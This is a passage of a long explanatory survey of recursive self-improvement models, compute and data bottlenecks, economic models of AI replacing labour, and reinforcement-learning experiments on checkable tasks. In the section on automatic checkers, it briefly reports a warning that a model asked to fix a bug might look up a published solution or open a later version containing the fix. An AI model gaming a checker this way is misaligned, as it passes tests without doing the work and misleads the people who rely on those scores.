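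The technology writer Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 guest post for Noahpinion, doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is about the value of extra researchers. Naam says the evidence on larger teams of AI agents suggests that each tenfold increase in their number adds the same fixed gain, or less, on hard problems. Such returns are much too weak to sustain the loop of AI improving AI. He also points out that, per researcher, OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

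But a thousand agents working on one hard problem are a poor model of a research laboratory, which has thousands of separate problems. Naam himself says that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of workers. His evidence is a good reason to expect λ below 1, but it can't be reliably extrapolated to a billion agents.

Other critics focus on β. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That is probably true, but the growth equation already accounts for it. r can be 1.4 even if ideas are getting harder to find quite quickly, as long as the number of automated researchers grows faster still.

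The historical estimates of r may also be biased. They come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to software may have depended on bigger computers. The estimates would then be too high for a laboratory whose computing power had stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. The data are not enough to tell whether r is above 1, and the figure of a year and a half assumes that the middle of a very wide range is right.

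### Fast growth without infinity

If the pattern of shrinking doubling times in Chan and colleagues' calculation continued for ever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Progress would reach ten times today's pace in month 17, and software quality would become infinite two months later. Nobody expects this, and Ord shows that the infinite result comes partly from the choice of equation.

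When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any growth faster than exponential ends at a *vertical asymptote*, a date by which A has exceeded every finite value. Growth can also outpace every exponential without reaching an asymptote, as it does when dA/dt is proportional to A × log A. This equation could apply if each automated researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew.

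Ord's main point is that improvement happens in steps. A system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work, and Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. Suppose the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first four generations take 11.25 months, and all later generations, however many, finish within about three weeks after that. Even if each generation adds only a fixed amount of ability, ability grows without limit before month 12. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a model of this kind in 1985, in which computers design faster computers and each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next.

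If every generation takes 3 months, there is no vertical asymptote, however good the improvements are. A system that starts with an ability of 10 and squares it every generation would reach 10^16 after a year, and its ability would still be finite after a century.

Ord proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the improvements add up to an infinite one. Exceeding one requirement by a huge margin can't make up for missing the other. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly. Generations of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months (6 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5), continued in the same way, shrink too slowly. Their sum grows without limit, so the curve has no asymptote.

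He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as a program rewriting the software tools around a fixed model, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. So he expects progress to speed up as AI replaces slow human steps, then settle into much faster exponential growth once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off.

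Ord's result counts against an intelligence explosion in the economists' sense of infinite growth in finite time, but it does much less to rule out one that compresses years of progress into months. If the minimum time per generation were one week and each generation were 30% better than the last, AI would improve almost threefold every month. Ord observes that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress each year.

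It also limits what anyone can learn from early measurements. A laboratory whose first two generations took 6 and 3 months could not tell whether the next would take 1.5 months or 2, and the two sequences lead to very different outcomes.

### The feedback loop as a chain of effects

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) address a more modest question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They build a series of models to determine whether AI progress has already reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and most of the others are university economists. The group prefers "self-sustaining acceleration" to "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply the latter term to any feedback at all and others only to fully autonomous growth, as METR's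 *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) explains.

Each model can be drawn as a set of arrows showing how one quantity affects another. For example, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The strength of each arrow is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

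There is also a direct arrow from the current level of efficiency to the speed of discovery, which represents how past progress makes the next idea easier or harder to find. Its strength in the growth equation is 1−β. Progress speeds up if the strengths of the direct arrow and the loop through AI add up to more than 1, or equivalently, if the loop's strength is greater than β.

Because the strengths multiply, one arrow with a strength near zero is enough to stop the loop. If experiments became the limiting factor and smarter AI no longer sped up discovery, the loop's strength would be about zero, however much each new algorithm improved the models.

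#### Narrow and broad capability

The same picture shows how AI research could advance rapidly while other work hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at economically valuable work in general. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research, so the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate doesn't depend on broad capability.

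For broad capability to speed up as well, better algorithms must keep improving general skills, and that link could weaken. Efficient training might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, while its skill at running a shop stalls for lack of relevant data. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might leave AI stuck on tasks where no automatic checker can score its answers.

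Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first. They describe a world with solutions to old mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. They admit that the boundary between narrow and broad capability is artificial, since easily checked work includes mathematics and much programming. Narrow progress could also quickly become broad if a system built to raise benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far less data, or to update its own parameters during use.

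#### Growth spurts

Acceleration can also begin and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A hundredfold improvement brings it to 50.5. Training cannot become more than twice as efficient unless someone also improves the other process.

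Low ceilings on improvement have the same effect. If a low-level program already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, AI can at most double the program's speed. Early gains will probably come in parts of AI research where changes are easy to test, such as making a finished model run faster. AI may be slower to help with designing new model architectures, which are harder to test.

METR has some evidence of gains running out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This was a single, heavily optimised task, so the agents may have had unusually few easy improvements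 left.

#### Money as part of the loop

The loops so far involve only software, but AI also earns money, which companies spend on computers and data that make the next system better. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run, does a skilled worker's job and brings in $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making more chips.

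Cunningham and colleagues show that loops of this kind add to the software loop, so the combination can pass the threshold even when neither would alone. This can happen before AI transforms the whole economy, because a single company's revenue is enough to buy more chips. But these loops are slower than the software loop, and they depend on people's consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

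### How strong the loop is now

To put numbers on the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into three factors, which must multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI;
- the response of AI capability to more efficient algorithms.

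They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models suggest that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The next tripling of efficiency will need three times as much research effort, so progress will slow down unless those 7 points make AI useful enough to triple that effort. This requires about 15% more research effort for each point.

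The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, tripling efficiency less than doubles research effort, and the loop has a bit under 60% of the strength it needs.

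Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a faster engineer speeds up only the parts of research that depend on engineers. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the recent figure would be about 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also say the response is probably rising, and Anthropic and its competitors have since released better models than those used in the calibration. METR's later study of Anthropic, quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, found that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

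The threshold is at least as uncertain as the observation, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows what happens if research effort triples each year and the rest of the calibration stays the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
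|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3 times (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training, a newer estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration is therefore useful mainly for showing which numbers matter, and its conclusion that the loop is still too weak could easily be wrong.

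Naam estimated, in what he later called a "tentative calibration", that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the numbers above imply that less than a doubling in strength would be enough.

A different estimate of one input, how much AI has added to research, could account for the whole gap between the two estimates. If the other two factors stay at Cunningham and colleagues' values, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that AI had raised research effort by between 28% and 64% over those 16 points, instead of fourfold. That is plausible. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI falls within Naam's range. Experiments are a narrow measure, though, since AI can also help people choose better ones. The true figure probably lies between the rise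 in experiments and the staff's own estimate of their productivity. On the calibration's other assumptions, the loop would then be too weak, but it is unclear by how much.

### Bottlenecks

All these calculations assume that nothing else limits progress. The most serious doubt is whether laboratories will have enough computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. Suppose that a trustworthy test of a new idea takes 1% of the computing power of a full training run. A laboratory with enough computers for ten full runs a year can test at most 1,000 ideas a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or ten million. More efficient algorithms don't necessarily remove this limit, because the laboratory will use them to train a better model on the same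 computers, and a trustworthy test may still take 1% of that run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

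The best reply is that researchers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will behave. If automated researchers learned to get reliable results from experiments a tenth of the size, the same laboratory could run 10,000 a year. They could also pick better ideas to test, which is why Lifland puts so much weight on research taste. Thinking faster helps much less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's later article, reckons that an automated researcher will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. But it would still have to wait a week for the result of a week-long experiment.

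A related worry is that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, is an example. If most progress is like this, a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers would gradually run out of improvements it could use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If the hardware stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but if it is true, the historical record is a poor guide to how fast that kind of progress would be.

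Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The same method suits much of AI research, where a system can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. It is harder to apply in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow. A data shortage may therefore only slightly slow AI's progress in AI research while greatly slowing its progress in everything else, which would widen the gap between narrow and broad capability.

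Training time also limits how quickly new generations can follow one another. The largest runs can last three months or more, so a company that retrains from scratch for each generation can complete at most about four a year. It can instead keep improving an existing model with further reinforcement learning or better tools. It can also make training more efficient. With algorithms ten times as efficient, it could train an equally good model in nine days instead of ninety, or train a better one for the full ninety days. Ord's result concerns this trade-off, because efficiency gains used to train better models don't shorten the generation time.

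People may also remain necessary for some of the work. If a tenth of each research project must run at human speed, and each step waits for the one before, even infinitely fast AI makes the project only ten times faster. The usual reply is that this share will shrink as AI improves. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors in which automation can still set off explosive growth if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues also say there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress.

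## Economic models of AI replacing human labour

Economists who study labour displacement usually treat a job as a set of tasks. For example, an insurance assessor checks the policy, visits the damaged building, estimates the cost of repairs and calms the owner. Software might take over checking the policy next year but never be able to calm the owner.

In the *task model*, a firm can use people or machines for each task and picks whichever costs less. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and checks four policies an hour costs $5 per policy. A machine that checks only one policy an hour would still replace the clerk if it cost less than $5 an hour to run. The firm switches as soon as the machine becomes cheaper, so it gains almost nothing at first. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains that the gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

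The effect on everyone else's work depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. When it is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks, because it is limited by the scarce tasks, which economists call *weak links*.

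### Nine hours out of ten

Suppose an economy makes only kitchen tables, and each table takes nine hours of office work and one hour of assembly. A thousand people (900 in offices and 100 in workshops) make 100 tables an hour, so each earns a tenth of a table an hour.

AI then makes the office work instant and almost free. If all 900 office workers move to assembly, the economy makes 1,000 tables an hour. Output and wages both rise tenfold, and better office software can't raise them further. But if none of the office workers can assemble tables, output stays at 100 tables an hour and 900 people have nothing to do.

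The tenfold limit also assumes that every table needs its full hour of assembly. The limit is higher if designers can save assembly time by inventing tables that snap together. Korinek and Suh (2024) derive a formula in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that puts maximum output at (1−Φ)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people produce without machines, where Φ is the automated share and σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1. If the displaced people do nothing, the exponent becomes −σ/(1−σ).

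| Elasticity | Half of tasks automated: displaced people idle | Half automated: they move to other tasks | 90% automated: idle | 90% automated: they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

Now suppose robots can assemble the tables as well. If an hour of either kind of work takes one unit of computing power, a table takes ten units, so each unit is worth a tenth of a table. Employers won't pay an assembler more than the value of the computing power a robot would use to do the same work. An assembler saves one unit an hour, so the hourly wage falls back to a tenth of a table, where it was before AI. If assembly is harder to automate and takes nine units an hour, a table takes 18 units. An assembler then saves nine of them and earns half a table an hour.

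Output no longer has a limit. In the first case, ten million units of computing power make a million tables an hour, and the thousand people make another 100. Their wages are no lower than before AI, but they earn only about 0.01% of all income.

### Wages before full automation

Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they require and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises steadily. They simulate four scenarios with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

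| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; fast growth starts sooner |
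| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, with a long tail of hard tasks | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The early collapse comes from a shortage of machines. When machines can do nearly every task but there are too few of them, some displaced people have to work alongside machines and earn what a machine earns. In the model, this happens when the automated share of tasks passes K/(K+L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, which puts the threshold at 82%. At the start, 61% of tasks are already automated. From there, more automation lowers wages unless the capital stock also grows. Full automation leaves the wage almost two thirds below its starting level.

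These numbers depend heavily on the chosen inputs. The 18% growth rate, for example, is the assumed output per unit of capital (0.5) minus depreciation (0.1) and impatience (0.04), all divided by 2. The idea of a race between automation and investment is more useful than any of the dates.

The bout of automation is the scenario closest to narrow superiority. Korinek and Suh give legal and cultural barriers as reasons for the long tail, but work that no automatic checker can score would have the same effect. AI that excelled only at checkable work could therefore cause years of low wages if that work made up a large enough share of the economy and AI took it over faster than investors could build machines. If AI took over that work slowly, average wages would keep rising.

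Average wages can hide large differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while most people's skills lose value. Even a long tail of tasks that only humans can do may not protect wages if land or minerals are scarce. If such a resource accounts for 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital.

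### When AI can do every task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as energy, logistics, science and decision-making, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary* work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps judging court cases, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

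The economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because enough of them already do it for less than computers would cost. As in the table economy, wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, output grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI, because people could otherwise set up an AI-free zone and work as they used to. But his starting point is an economy with no computing power, and he assumes that nothing else is scarce. Today's workers already earn more because of machines, and an AI-free zone would have to compete for land, energy and equipment. The fall in wages from today's level that Korinek and Suh model is therefore compatible with Restrepo's proof.

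The limit may also be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates, from 2023 or earlier, of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. By those estimates, the computers have the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Better algorithms might do a person's work with far less computing power than a brain uses, but these estimates give no reason to expect labour's share to vanish soon.

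Wages during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, each breakthrough replaces a group of workers at once. People whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a large premium, which disappears once AI can do their last remaining task.

If AI excels only at checkable work, Restrepo's first assumption fails. That premium could then last, provided the uncheckable work is a bottleneck. Decisions such as where to build a power station can't be scored quickly and are probably a bottleneck, so people who make them well would become more valuable as other work got cheaper. Hand embroidery is also hard to score, but an economy can grow without more of it.

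### Work that needs a body

In the Brookings paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an *intelligence sector*, which covers everything that people can do remotely, and a *physical sector*, which covers the rest, including surgery and classroom teaching. In their model, AI improves quickly in the first sector, while machines, buildings and robots improve slowly in the second. Since each sector needs the other, extra intelligence eventually adds almost nothing to output, which they call *intelligence saturation*.

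The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between the intelligence and physical sectors, a figure taken from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing. If the physical sector earns half of all income and stays the same size, unlimited intelligence would multiply output in the model by at most about 2.8.

In the baseline simulation, automation pushes people out of intelligence work and into physical work. Wages rise at first because cheap intelligence makes physical workers more productive, then fall as too many people move into the same jobs. But Kording and Marinescu chose two of the settings to illustrate this rise and fall. When they give the physical sector more weight, wages rise throughout. If the amount of AI doubles every six months while automation proceeds, wages rise and then level off. The simulations are useful for identifying which assumptions affect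 wages, but not for predicting what will happen to them.

The effect on wages depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between the sectors. If remote services can easily replace physical ones (for example, a video course instead of a teacher in the room), wages are more likely to fall during automation, but in the long run they can grow without limit as AI expands.

Kording and Marinescu would model AI that can automate only checkable work by capping the automated share of intelligence work below 100%. Some people would then keep their desk jobs, fewer would move into physical work, and automation might stop before wages started to fall. Negotiating mergers and mending roofs would both be weak links, the first because its results are hard to check and the second because it is physical. The model's main weakness is its assumption that the physical sector stays hard to automate. If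 AI learned to design and control cheap robots, physical work would no longer be protected from automation.

### Weak links and the growth record

Charles Jones argues from history that such bottlenecks are powerful. An ordinary desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person still grows at roughly 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

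*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports some of his examples. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it free would help only modestly. Replacing all cognitive labour, which Jones puts at half of all inputs, would raise output by 19%.

The 19% figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. It matches the first column of the table of ceilings above, with an elasticity of 0.2 and the displaced people idle. If they all found other useful work, output would more than double. If the elasticity were also 0.5, output would quadruple. The 19% is therefore better treated as an illustration of how small the gain could be than as a central estimate.

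Jones and Tonetti try to measure weak links in the historical record. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023. (This measure excludes growth from using more workers and machines.) Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks rather than from making the same machines better. They got their list of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

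In one of their two simulations of the future, AI continues the pattern of the whole business sector, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry, and income becomes infinite around 2060. The infinity comes from the equations, as in the models of self-improvement, but the simulation still shows that growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. AI that excelled only at checkable work would never cause that explosion, so the slow simulation is the better guide to narrow superiority.

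Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts much earlier automation and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The historical record can't settle this disagreement, because each earlier machine took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. Broad displacement would require AI that could also do whatever work people moved to next.

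### From capability to adoption

All these models separate what machines can do from what they cost, but most assume that firms switch as soon as machines are cheaper, whereas real firms take longer. Narayanan made this delay the focus of a talk to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that no milestone an AI company reaches in its laboratory, even recursive self-improvement, will suddenly put everyone out of work.

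Narayanan describes four stages: better models, products built on them, early use, and the reorganisation of work, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. They took about 40 years to work out that they could send electricity wherever a machine needed it, and so arrange the whole factory as an assembly line, with new ways of hiring and training to match.

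Reliability is another obstacle. Two agents can both score 70% on a test of insurance claims, but one that always gets the same 70% right can take over those claims, while one that has a 70% chance of getting any particular claim right can't safely take over any of them. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

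Narayanan also applies a version of the weak-link argument to software engineering. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If coding became instant, an engineer would work 1.5 times as fast. He thinks machines will keep taking over checkable tasks and people will spend more time judging the results.

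This is a strong argument against sudden mass unemployment but a weaker one against displacement over 20 years, since Narayanan himself expects the obstacles to give way gradually even if models stop improving.

New firms might not need those 20 years. An insurer founded with AI in mind has no clerks to retrain, no old software to connect and no departments to merge. Suppose it employs 20 people where a rival employs 2,000, charges less, and attracts a fifth of the established insurers' remaining customers each year. After five years the old insurers have lost two thirds of their business, even if none of them has automated anything. The pace of adoption then depends on how fast customers switch, and in some industries they switch much faster than companies reorganise. Reed's suggestion that AI companies might run whole industries themselves is an extreme version of this.

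A new firm avoids only some of the obstacles. It still needs a licence, financial reserves and someone who is legally liable for its mistakes. Unreliable software would hurt it more than its rivals, because it has no experienced staff to notice when the system approves duplicate claims. How easily it can win customers also depends on the industry, since people switch car insurers more readily than hospitals.

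Narayanan wants governments to prevent companies that AI owns and runs, because he thinks they would damage human dignity and democracy. He may be right, but this is an argument about what the law should be. If nothing but a law would stop such firms, the slowness of existing companies isn't much protection.

A firm with no people would need AI that is good at uncheckable work, such as deciding which risks to insure when the losses may take ten years to appear. But an insurer could undercut its rivals without full automation if twenty people made those decisions and software did everything else. AI with narrow superiority could therefore still replace most of the workers in an industry whose routine work is easy to check.

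### Where the predictions differ

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe two broad futures for human expertise, one in which it moves to new kinds of work and one in which cheaper machines remove its economic value. The models imply something closer to the first under narrow superiority and closer to the second under broad displacement.

| | Narrow superiority | Broad displacement |
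|---|---|---|
| Pay for work that AI can't check or do well | Rises if the work is a bottleneck | Rises at first, then falls to the cost of the computers that can do it |
| Labour's share of income | Can fall for a time, but stays well above zero if hard tasks remain common enough | Falls towards zero |
| Output | Limited by the remaining human tasks | Grows with computing power |
| Displaced workers | Move to uncheckable or physical work, if they can | Find no large category of work where people stay scarce |

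Narrow superiority and the broader replacement of labour can look alike for years. Wages collapse in both the bout of automation and the aggressive AGI scenario, but recover only in the first. People whose work AI can't do could earn a large pay premium in either case, since in Restrepo's model the premium lasts until AI learns the last task. Average wages are therefore a poor early signal. The clearest sign would be the pay of people who do essential desk work with no checkable answers. If it fell towards the cost of running the software, AI would have spread beyond narrow superiority.

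## Training experiments where answers cannot be checked automatically

Economic models must include assumptions about whether AI can pass human level on work that is hard to check (b) and whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work (f). Researchers can test parts of both assumptions by training an AI model and measuring what changes. Most published tests use small models that anyone can download and retrain.

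### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and an automatic checker accepts three. Each accepted attempt scores 1 and each rejected one scores 0, so the average is 0.375. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, use a common version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the training program subtracts this average from each score. Each accepted attempt then counts +0.625 and each rejected one −0.375. The program adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to these numbers, making every token of the accepted attempts slightly more likely and every token of the rejected ones slightly less likely.

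The checker doesn't show which steps were good, so if an accepted attempt includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. This averages out only over many attempts, so each check has to be quick. A standard run in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiment involves 102,400 attempts at toy puzzles. A lawyer who spent ten minutes grading each of that many memos would need more than eight years of full-time work.

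The checker also has to be fast, because the model can't be adjusted again until the scores are in. It has to be hard to fool, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers in early 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter. One warned that a model asked to fix a bug might search for a published solution, or open a later version of the program that already contains the fix.

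Finally, the model must succeed occasionally. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and training doesn't change the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

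Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how often a model must succeed with a rare strategy for reinforcement learning to teach it. They trained tiny language models on millions of text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the original games, models learned to switch in nine in ten runs with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs, and reinforcement learning made them use the hammer even less because the key kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as many attempts, models learned to switch in 15 of 20 runs even at 1 in 232. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups with at least one win by hammer, and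 about 35 such groups gave a model an even chance of learning to switch.

Rare skills can therefore be taught this way, but doing so takes a lot of compute. Skills that the model never shows are harder to teach. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), standard training with pass-or-fail scores collapsed on programming problems that the starting model never solved.

### New skills or more reliable old ones

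If training only reinforces what a model already does sometimes, it may not add any ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so this measure reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

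Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

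Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but they do not accept the conclusion drawn from it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight attempts per problem. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. But some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training. The average did not show these gains because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

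Their explanation is that a model with one success in eight is already almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't improve the result and only makes the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. (They score a failure as −1, so a group of eight failures can still teach the model what to avoid.)

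Other experiments also suggest that training adds to what a model can do. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that concentrating small models on answers they already favoured gave limited gains, and that rewarding correct answers helped much more. After three rounds of training, the agent in *KARL* (2026) scored higher with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning taught models to combine simple skills into new ones, but only if they already had the simple skills.

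Whether training can give a model new abilities was still an open question in November 2026, according to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). The most likely answer is that it can build them from skills the model learned in pretraining. A model that can already keep accounts, estimate demand and haggle might learn to combine these skills to run a shop, provided there is a way to score the result.

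### Transfer from mathematics and code

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one with reinforcement learning, using an answer checker, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of their tests.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
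|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

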